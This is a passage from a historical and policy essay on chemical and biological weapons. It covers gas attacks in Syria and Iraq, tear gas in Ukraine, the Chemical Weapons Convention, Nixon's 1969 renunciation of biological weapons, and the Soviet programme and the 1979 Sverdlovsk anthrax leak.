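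Schneider and Lütkefend think the government chose distant targets for its gas attacks as collective punishment, rather than to keep the gas away from its own troops. The government's use of conventional bombs supports their view. The same units dropped improvised explosive bombs on the same kinds of town, even though explosives do not drift and so gave them no such reason to choose distant targets.

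### Why unpredictability was tolerable

Control over a weapon matters only to a user who wants to spare somebody. Syrian commanders regarded the population of a rebel town as a target, so a cloud that drifted into the next street still reached people they meant to hurt. The victims in Halabja and Idlib also had little or no protection, unlike soldiers with masks, so even a poorly aimed attack could do great harm.

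Because gas also worked by frightening people, its users had even less need to control it precisely. In the final campaign against Eastern Ghouta in 2018, rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks, yet survivors almost unanimously recalled the fear of gas. Douma surrendered the day after the gas attack of 7 April. Gas was not the only reason, because people in the town were already hungry, overcrowded and under constant bombardment, but a member of its negotiating committee said that fear of another attack had increased the pressure to surrender.

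The decision to use gas was easier for Syria because the targets were away from its own troops, but Iraq's use of gas at Faw suggests that this distance was not essential. Fear of defeat better explains why the gas campaigns began than why they continued. Iraq turned to gas when Iran was advancing, and Syria's chlorine attacks surged in 2014 and 2015 as rebels gained ground, but Iraq was winning when it used gas at Faw, as was Syria at Douma.

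Both governments faced opponents who could not retaliate with chemical weapons, and outsiders were slow to punish them. In Syria, gas probably had only modest military value beyond its substitute (V − S), because explosive bombs could achieve most of the same effects. Gas was still worth using because the expected harm to the government's own side and the political penalty (H + P) were together even smaller. Both governments did face some political penalty, since Syria denied the attacks and Iraq claimed that it was responding to Iranian gas, which neither would have needed to do if nobody had objected.

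The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France after the Douma attack. Schneider and Lütkefend credit these strikes with restoring deterrence, since they found no sarin attacks after the first strike and no chlorine attacks after the second. The claim is stronger for sarin than for chlorine, because chlorine attacks continued for a year after the first strike, and by the second the government had nearly finished its campaign around Damascus and had less need of gas.

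### What the Chemical Weapons Convention changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1993 and took effect in 1997, goes further than the Geneva Protocol. Its 193 members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, even against an enemy that has used them first. They must declare any stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles members had declared by then.

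The Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when somebody uses it to poison people. This definition stops a state from evading the ban by using an unlisted chemical, but it also means inspectors cannot remove every possible weapon from a country that needs chlorine.

Under the Convention, Syria gave up a large stock of agents far more lethal than chlorine, and inspectors verified the destruction of 27 declared production facilities. Otherwise, more of the later attacks might have resembled the one at Ghouta. The government still hid part of its programme. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards, but they could not search the country against the government's will. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria did nothing. In 2021 the members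 suspended some of Syria's rights, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. France warned that the find only began to reveal the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

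In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. The American representative told the Security Council that the munitions awaiting destruction were empty (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026), so the bombs are better evidence of concealment than of a large surviving stock of gas. Eighteen suspects were in custody by October, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In early November inspectors identified what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

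The OPCW also says that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them, and that the Syrian army opened an investigation. When a government collapses, a hidden arsenal is harder to guard than a declared one because the next authorities may not know where everything is.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it "as a method of warfare". One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot tell at once whether a gas is lethal, and may reply with something worse. For example, the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said the army had identified the gas in only 15 of 323 attacks recorded in one month of 2024.

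OPCW laboratories first confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian front in November 2024. The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* (2025) reports a third confirmation the following June, which did not assign blame to either side. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, assisted by the OPCW, attributed a drone attack of September 2024 to Russian forces (Quell, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, 2026). Ukraine claims about 14,000 similar incidents, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The laboratories' findings are solid for the samples they tested, but they do not confirm Ukraine's total.

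The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shot at them in the open. The Russians did the killing with bullets and shells. Drones had made this practical without Russian infantry close by, so a shift in the wind might waste a grenade but would rarely endanger the side that dropped it.

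## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1970

Iraq and Syria used gas even though it drifted, but the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 on the grounds that they could not be controlled. Nixon did not invent this argument, since American officials had already made it in secret papers. It was probably not the main reason, though. The United States had little use for biological weapons once it had nuclear ones, and within three months Nixon also gave up toxins, even though they cannot spread from one victim to another.

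### What the Army held and why officials doubted they could control it

By the late 1960s the US Army had stocks of two lethal germs, anthrax and tularemia, and three meant to make people too ill to fight: brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. It also had two toxins, which are nonliving poisons made by living organisms. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, gives this list in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), his review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme. In a secret summary of the subject from October 1969, National Security Council staff also mention stocks of crop diseases such as wheat rust.

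General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the biological stockpiles came to pounds rather than tons, according to minutes collected in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (ed. Mauroni, 2014). Wheeler cannot have been counting the wheat rust, because the Army replaced 16 tons of it a year. All the agents decayed in storage and needed regular replacement, so the stocks would soon have spoiled even if the government had not destroyed them. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was harder to replace. It could begin production in 30 days, but once closed it would take two or three years to reopen.

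Officials had several reasons to doubt that they could control these weapons. The germs took days or weeks to make anyone ill, so an attacker would not see the result until it was too late to change anything. Weather affected where the germs went, as it did with gas. Unlike gas, they might also mutate after release, or infect wild animals, which could keep passing them back to people.

Contagion was the most serious worry, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an attack infects N people and each case infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a total of about

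N / (1 − R)

cases. A thousand initial infections with R at 0.5 would lead to about 2,000 cases altogether. With R at 0.9 there would be about 10,000. Above 1, the outbreak grows until immunity, medicine or quarantine stops it. The attacker has some influence over N but almost none over R. If a disease does not pass between people at all, R is zero and the harm stops with the people whom the attack itself infected.

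It was also unclear how badly the milder agents, known as incapacitants, would hurt people. When Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked whether they might kill people who were already weak, an admiral acknowledged that some children, old people and invalids would probably die. Kissinger later told Nixon that the American incapacitants were lethal to anyone without two nurses.

### From Laird's request to the options paper

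Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes his memorandum in a collection of documents with commentary. Laird's reason was political, since he expected growing criticism of the government's policies. Much of the criticism concerned tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968, an open-air test of nerve gas at the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had also accidentally killed 3,000 sheep by Tucker's figure, or about 6,000 by other accounts.

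On 28 May Kissinger ordered the study, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM-59). It was to cover the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons, and how the United States tested and stored them. Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, also sent him studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

The President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own report that summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stocks and build no new ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October. He added that if Nixon agreed, the President should publicize the decision widely to overcome the public's distrust.

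The Pentagon was less united, and its officials produced two papers with opposite conclusions, one of which described biological weapons as reliable and controllable. People with access to the secret programme could still disagree about whether the weapons were controllable after a quarter of a century of work on them. Laird intervened in August. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that he wanted the Pentagon's contribution to reflect the views of every interested part of the department and wanted officials to consult him on the main policy questions. The contribution was late, and Kissinger extended the study's deadline to 5 October.

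Kissinger discussed a draft with senior officials from several departments on 30 October. The minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (National Security Council, 1969), show that Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, defended the weapons almost alone. Kissinger asked him why the United States would need them if it was already using nuclear weapons in a war. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

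Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought commanders would rarely choose biological weapons, because the germs took time to incubate and people's reactions to them were uncertain. If somebody could develop an effective chemical incapacitant, he would prefer it as a controllable substitute, since it would act quickly and predictably and would not be contagious.

The officials at this meeting had the summary in which the National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" because nobody could be confident of confining their effects, even within a large target area. The staff concluded that lethal agents had no clearly defined military use. Their reasons were that the agents were unreliable and could get out of control, would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and would be a slow means of retaliation. They saw a possible advantage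 in the milder agents only if the United States used them first, against an unprepared enemy in the developing world who could not escalate.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's full options paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), was ready on 10 November. It listed uncertain control of the affected area as one of three arguments against keeping lethal biological weapons. Kissinger then condensed the options for Nixon. His summary of the case against the weapons, which Mauroni reprints, began with nuclear weapons already deterring a strategic biological attack. Uncertain control came next, in the same line as uncertain effectiveness, followed by the danger that first use would lead to escalation and would break international law in the eyes of most nations. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured only defensive research. Kissinger recommended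 that option, with just enough offensive research to avoid technological surprise.

### The decision

Nixon opened the National Security Council meeting of 18 November by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said "we have little real knowledge" about it. Wheeler argued for keeping the stocks and the option to produce more. He said the stocks deterred an enemy from using such weapons, and the programme cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. Without biological weapons of its own, the United States might have to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons and risk further escalation.

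DuBridge doubted that retaliation would work. The effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear, and the United States might need another two weeks to reply. If the American germs also took two weeks to incubate, the enemy would not feel the reply until six weeks after the original attack. DuBridge also told Nixon, "We don't know how it spreads", and said that scientists were unsure about possible epidemics.

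Shortly afterwards Wheeler gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said, and he asked only for a minimal defensive research programme. Less than three weeks earlier, Vannoy had insisted on much more. Neither man had much to lose by the change, because the Joint Chiefs cared more about nerve gas, which was still under discussion.

Laird argued for renunciation mainly to protect American chemical weapons. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, which he thought the United States needed for deterrence. He warned that the country was close to losing its chemical capability and wanted separate policies for chemical and biological weapons. He had telephoned Kissinger the evening before to complain that the options paper neglected public relations, and told him that "biological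 warfare cannot be supported by anyone".

Congress was already making chemical and biological weapons harder to keep. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) reports that a law restricting the transport, open-air testing, purchase and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological agents came into force on 19 November, the day after the meeting.

On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The renunciation did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Nixon restricted chemical weapons much less. He repeated an existing promise not to use lethal chemicals first and extended it to incapacitating ones, but he kept the right to hold both and to use them in retaliation. He also asked the Senate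 to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM-35, put the decision into effect the same day. Its first provision required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. Laird had been asking for that since the summer. The order still allowed offensive research needed for defence, which later made the renunciation harder for outsiders to believe.

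Nixon's statement had not mentioned toxins, and officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin made by staphylococcus bacteria. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research. In February 1970, after another review, Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins.

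### Whether the stated reason was true

Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". He points first to the Army's field trials, including twenty night-time tests over the Pacific in 1964 in which scientists released live germs upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. He concludes from these and other trials that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and that an attack on the population of a whole city was feasible. Tucker answers Nixon's warning of global epidemics by saying that none of the agents in the American arsenal passed from person to person, which means that R in the arithmetic above was zero.

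These objections are strong, but they do not address all of the officials' concerns. The Pacific trials took place over open sea in a steady breeze, where prediction is easier than in a city or a mountain valley. They also measured the effects of the cloud on monkeys rather than people. McRae told the October meeting that the government had little data on how well biological weapons would work even against an island, and that it was unclear how much they would disable people. A trial that shows where germs will go may not show what they will do to an army or what will become of them afterwards.

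A disease can also outlast an attack without passing from person to person. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, and tularemia lives in rabbits, rodents and ticks. Mosquitoes carry Venezuelan equine encephalitis between animals and people, so an attacker who released it near horses could not be sure how far it would spread. Wheat rust spreads from field to field on the wind, although Tucker's claim was only about human disease. These examples support Nixon's more modest claim that the consequences were unpredictable, but not his talk of global epidemics.

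Nixon also gave up weapons the United States might have developed later, some of which could have been contagious. His statement was therefore more accurate about biological weapons in general than about those stored at Pine Bluff.

Tucker's criticism leaves open whether officials believed the stated reason. If Kissinger and DuBridge feared an epidemic, that fear could have influenced the decision even if it was mistaken. The minutes suggest that they did fear one. DuBridge raised the possibility in a secret meeting, where he had no public audience, and McRae implied that biological incapacitants were contagious. When Kissinger asked Vannoy about an epidemic crossing Europe, the admiral did not say that the agents in the arsenal could not pass between people, though that would have been a much better answer than the one he gave. He may not have known this, or he may have been thinking of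 other agents. Either way, this fact, on which Tucker relies, does not seem to have played much part in the discussion.

A later American military thesis on the ban concluded that problems with using the weapons were decisive, which also suggests that the practical doubts were more than an excuse. But those problems include slow onset, which does not necessarily make a weapon uncontrollable. Even a perfectly confined disease would have been a poor way to stop Soviet tanks if it took two weeks to appear.

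### What the government kept and what it gave up

If the United States gave up biological weapons mainly because it could not control them, it should have been willing to keep weapons it could control. It kept most of its roughly 30,000 tons of lethal chemicals, which fits that prediction fairly well, since nerve gas acts quickly and does not multiply. But the best-known recent loss of control, which killed sheep near Dugway, had involved nerve gas, and Nixon responded to the general outcry by giving up biological weapons. Regis suggested that the Dugway accident influenced the decision, but Tucker is right that it was an odd reason to renounce a different kind of weapon. The accident may have mattered by making Congress and the public hostile to both kinds.

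Fear of losing control is a weaker explanation for the decision to give up toxins, which do not multiply, mutate or infect wild animals. They are like chemical weapons in this respect, and Nixon had just decided to keep those, so he could have kept toxins on the same terms. One likely reason he gave them up is that they had little military value, as the Joint Chiefs' lack of interest suggests. Another is that a factory growing bacteria for toxins would look very much like one growing them to cause disease, so keeping toxins would have made the renunciation of biological weapons less convincing.

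Anthrax offers a further test, because it was no easier to confine in 1944 than in 1969. In the spring of 1944 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use against Germany if Hitler began biological warfare. The Americans built a large factory in Indiana that was still preparing for production when the war ended. When Churchill made his request, neither government had a nuclear weapon with which to threaten Germany instead.

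In the rule's terms, nuclear weapons raised S, the value of the best substitute, until V − S was close to zero. A nuclear weapon counts as a controllable substitute, even though its fallout drifts, because it destroys its target at once and the side that fires it can see what it has done. Nuclear weapons probably contributed more to the abandonment of biological weapons than any new discovery about how germs behave.

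The main change by 1969 was political. The National Security Council staff described the political costs of keeping a full biological capability as "unacceptable" and saw no military advantage to offset them. Nuclear weapons alone do not explain Nixon's decision, since the United States had possessed them for 24 years and had kept building its biological arsenal for most of that time. The Army opened the Pine Bluff factory in 1953, eight years after Hiroshima.

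### Vietnam, poorer states and public credit

Tucker thinks Nixon may have wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War while protecting the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. There is strong evidence for the second motive, because Laird made that argument to Nixon in person. The evidence on Vietnam is less direct, but the administration took care to protect its freedom to use tear gas there, and several people at the November meeting discussed how to ratify the Geneva Protocol without giving up that freedom. By renouncing biological weapons it did not need, the government could appear restrained without giving up anything its troops were using.

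Tucker finds it more plausible than the Dugway theory that American planners wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring biological weapons, which are cheap and might serve as a "poor man's atomic bomb" against a nuclear power. On this view, Nixon deliberately misled other governments when he claimed that the weapons had little military use. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. However, staff officials were also secretly telling their superiors that the weapons had no clear military use, and these officials had nothing to gain by misleading them. A wish to discourage other states may have made renunciation more attractive, but officials are unlikely to have privately believed the opposite of what Nixon told the world.

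Nixon wanted credit for the decision. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that former President Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this or other recent arms control successes, because neither the public nor foreign leaders had confidence in him. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so they may not have considered it a great sacrifice.

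The minutes show less sign of a moral taboo, although Tucker thinks a long-standing revulsion against poison and disease has made states reluctant to use biological weapons. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use them first, even if it could do so secretly. Ronald Spiers of the State Department, who opposed keeping the weapons, replied that he could imagine some circumstances for first use. If revulsion influenced the decision, it probably did so through public opinion, which made the programme hard to defend.

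Loss of control therefore contributed to the decision by making the weapons less useful to commanders, who could not plan around unpredictable effects, and by giving the government a respectable public reason for renunciation. The expected harm to the American side (H in the rule) was a smaller consideration. Kissinger came close to raising it when he asked about Europe, but most of the discussion was about whether the weapons would work and whether the United States needed them.

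### The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing inspectors

In 1969 Britain was already proposing a treaty against biological weapons alone. Spiers said the proposal had little support, mainly because many governments wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. Nixon's decision made agreement easier, since the United States could now accept a treaty banning weapons it had already renounced. More than 100 nations, including the United States, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It forbids them to possess biological or toxin weapons but allows defensive research. Tucker calls it the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

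The British draft would have let the United Nations investigate complaints but did not provide for routine on-site inspections, and the final Convention had no inspectors either. Vannoy had told the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" of finding out whether another country could produce biological weapons. But Kissinger observed that an inspector would have to be very intrusive even to tell whether a factory was making biological agents, and more so to tell whether they were for attack or defence. When he asked whether the United States would object to such inspections of its own plants, Spiers said there would be "complications".

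Defensive research is hard to separate from offensive research, partly because scientists need some of the agent itself to test a vaccine or a detector. Vannoy even said that defensive research was impossible without offensive weapons to test it on. McRae thought that the difference lay in engineering for quick production, but another official said that it was hard to draw a line. A treaty that allowed defensive research and banned offensive research would therefore depend a good deal on the researchers' intentions, which an inspector cannot see in a laboratory.

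Renouncing the weapons first also made it easier for Washington to accept a treaty without inspection. Normally a state fears that its rival will gain an advantage by cheating. The Americans had already decided to do without biological weapons whatever anyone else did, so they lost little by signing. One State Department official said in October 1969 that verification would be a less acute problem if the United States limited itself to research. Another said that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever benefit it might bring. This was sensible if Soviet biological weapons were of little use, as American officials believed their own to be, but riskier if those officials were wrong.

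The Soviet Union signed the Convention and secretly broke it on a large scale, which is why Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". Tucker considers this too harsh, because many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can know how many, but Regis would also need to show that an American stockpile would have restrained the Soviet programme, which began in 1928 and continued while the United States had a stockpile.

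In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small collection of germs and toxins despite Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox, which spreads from person to person. Wampler thinks such revelations, along with the ambiguity of defensive research, helped persuade the Soviets that the United States had never really stopped its biological weapons program. Inspectors might have reduced that suspicion, though they could easily have missed a cache this small.

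Governments later tried to add a protocol with monitoring and compliance rules to the Convention. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the proposed protocol because it doubted that the rules would make compliance verifiable and feared that they would expose defensive research and trade secrets.

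## The Soviet biological programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In the late 1960s some officials in the Soviet Ministry of Defence thought the country's biological weapons programme was achieving little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Americans who advised Nixon to give up biological weapons had much the same reasons. The Soviet leadership nevertheless decided, at some point between 1969 and 1971, to build a much larger programme. In 1979 a military plant leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the programme continued until at least 1992.

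### Expansion as the Americans stopped

The Soviet Union had more direct experience of losing control of biological weapons than American officials did when they debated the subject. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two earlier accidents. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's biological institute, caught plague during a vaccine experiment, travelled to Moscow before he felt ill, and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s the military tested a smallpox weapon on another island, in the Aral Sea. The wind carried the virus to a research ship, and a scientist on board brought it back to the port of Aralsk, where several people died. The second accident probably came too late to influence the decision to expand the programme, but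 the government did not reverse that decision afterwards.

The reasons for the expansion are uncertain because the documents are still secret. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed scientists from the programme, but none had clearance to see top-level decisions. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, the two most important figures were Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology, which had fallen far behind the West because the government had suppressed genetics for a generation. He supposedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov, who ran the programme for the General Staff, needed an answer to the officials who saw no use for the programme.

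Genetic engineering suited both Ovchinnikov and Smirnov because it let them promise new germs designed for war, whereas the sceptics had judged biological weapons by the germs the army already had. In the rule's terms, the two men raised the expected value of the weapon (V) without having to show any results. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that Soviet stocks in 1990 still contained no genetically modified germs.

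Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines but secretly answered to the General Staff. A secret order of 1971 called for its creation, and FAS's *Biopreparat* dates its founding to 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Its civilian business explained why it needed laboratories and fermenters. Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because some cover only Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, including those of three ministries, while FAS counts about 40 in Biopreparat alone. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts the whole programme's staff at 25,000 to 32,000, but about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, so the total overstates the effort that went into weapons.

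### Contagion at a distance

The Soviet arsenal, unlike the American one, included smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only guess how the General Staff meant to use them. Zilinskas draws on their guesses and the strategic thinking of the time to suggest that contagious germs would have suited an attack on North America, where they could spread among the survivors of a nuclear war. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, but a contagious germ would have been a poor choice there because it could easily have spread to neighbouring countries where few people were vaccinated against smallpox.

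On this account, Soviet planners considered contagion tolerable if an ocean separated them from the victims. German planners reasoned similarly in 1918 when they kept mustard gas off ground their own infantry meant to take. But an ocean is a less dependable limit, because the attacker cannot tell how many people will carry the disease across it. Most Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox, but their vaccinations would have been less reassuring if the programme had succeeded in its aim of producing germs that overcame vaccines.

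Leitenberg's findings fit this account badly. The delivery systems he could confirm relied on medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, though FAS lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery. If Leitenberg is right, the realistic targets were Europe and China, from which an epidemic could most easily have spread back to the Soviet Union. Either the military had not yet built weapons that could reach the distant targets, or it worried less about rebound than Zilinskas supposes.

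### The belief that the renunciation was a hoax

All the former weapons scientists interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets had some reason for this suspicion. Nixon's order had left room for some offensive research, and a Soviet official who knew that his own government hid weapons work in civilian institutes could easily imagine the Americans doing the same.

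American agencies made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 the agent's messages claimed that a secret American offensive programme was continuing. These messages came while the Soviet leadership was deciding whether to expand its own programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

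Leitenberg has given different assessments of how much the deception mattered. His 2012 book with Zilinskas, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggested that the false belief about the Americans "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax programme. Two years later he concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it made any. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence.

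Soviet intelligence failed to find the supposed American programme over the next two decades, but the Soviet programme did not shrink. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services had enough raw information to know that the Americans had stopped, but did not necessarily pass it on. Many of those who attended the briefings may have believed that the American programme existed. The officials who ran the Soviet programme seem to have used this belief more as a justification than as a reason, since the lack of evidence never weakened it.

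### The leak and the story about meat

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The military microbiology facility there, Compound 19, produced anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machinery then ran for several hours. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues give a similar account, which they attribute to local sources, in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016). No official investigation has confirmed this account.

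People began to fall ill on 4 April 1979. Doctors identified anthrax a week later, and officials told the public that it came from infected meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. They also sent fire brigades to wash buildings and trees and had unpaved streets asphalted, which made more sense against spores that had fallen from the air. Clinics gave at least one dose of vaccine to about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the outbreak ended without a quarantine. A similar leak of smallpox might have been much harder to stop.

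The number of deaths is uncertain, partly because the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Soviet physicians who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to infected meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues listed 66 deaths. They started with 68 names on a government list for compensating families, removed three because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Some witnesses put the toll at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The best-documented figure is 66, but it is a minimum.

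Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy health minister at the time of the outbreak, helped write the Soviet account. Zilinskas records that a General Burgasov had earlier been a deputy head of the country's defences against biological weapons, so the deputy minister probably knew what Compound 19 was for. Meselson and the other Americans who met the Soviet physicians in 1988 still found the meat story plausible, though they thought it needed more evidence.

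### Matching the victims to the wind

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. They didn't have the hospital records, so they worked from the compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and families, which the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed. They identified 77 patients, including 11 survivors, and tried to establish where each had been during the day in the first week of April 1979.

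The team had both home and workplace addresses for 66 of these patients, a number that matches the death toll but includes some survivors. On a map, 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Infected meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so it could not easily explain this pattern.

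The evidence for the date came from five men who neither lived nor normally worked in the strip. From Monday 2 April they had attended military reserve classes at the army base next to Compound 19, going home each evening, so if they breathed in the spores there, they did so on or after that day. The city's airport records show that the wind blew along the line of cases from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April. It did not do so again before the first patient fell ill, and rarely did for the rest of the month. A single release during the day on 2 April therefore explains both the place and the timing of the cases.

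One possible objection was that people kept falling ill for almost six weeks, when doctors had thought that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to appear. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. Another was that there should have been many more cases close to the compound. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people, though each receives a smaller dose. They could not explain why none of the patients was under 24, and they had not been able to interview people inside Compound 19.

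Autopsy evidence supported the map. Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue from 42 victims, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported their evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team estimated that the whole release weighed less than a gram, which helps explain why nobody in the street noticed it.

Later genetic work identified the kind of anthrax that had escaped. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) found that it belonged to a group common in Europe and Asia. This was consistent with claims that the Soviet weapons strain came from a rodent caught in the city of Kirov in the 1950s. Sahl and colleagues then reconstructed most of the genome from two victims' tissue. It closely resembled natural strains and two vaccine strains, with no sign of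 genetic engineering. Earlier tests had found hints of more than one strain in other victims, so a mixture remains possible. The genome alone fits a natural outbreak as well as it fits a leak, so the case against the military still rests on the map of cases, the wind direction and the autopsies.

### Why the accident did not end the programme

The military closed the plant in Sverdlovsk and moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. After the plague deaths of 1937, it had also moved the work further from a large city. If a missing filter caused the leak, moving production was a reasonable precaution, as better filters would have been. The accident showed a need for safer factories but was only a weak reason not to use anthrax in war. The cloud had followed the wind in a narrow line and had not started a wider epidemic, which an officer who wanted the weapon could have found encouraging.

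The people who ran the programme faced few consequences for the leak. The dead were Soviet citizens, but their families did not know what had killed them. The political and legal consequences (P in the rule) also stayed small abroad, because the United States could accuse the Soviet Union but could not prove the charge. The treaty, which Washington had accepted in 1972 without inspectors, gave no outside body the right to inspect Compound 19, and this now protected an active weapons programme.

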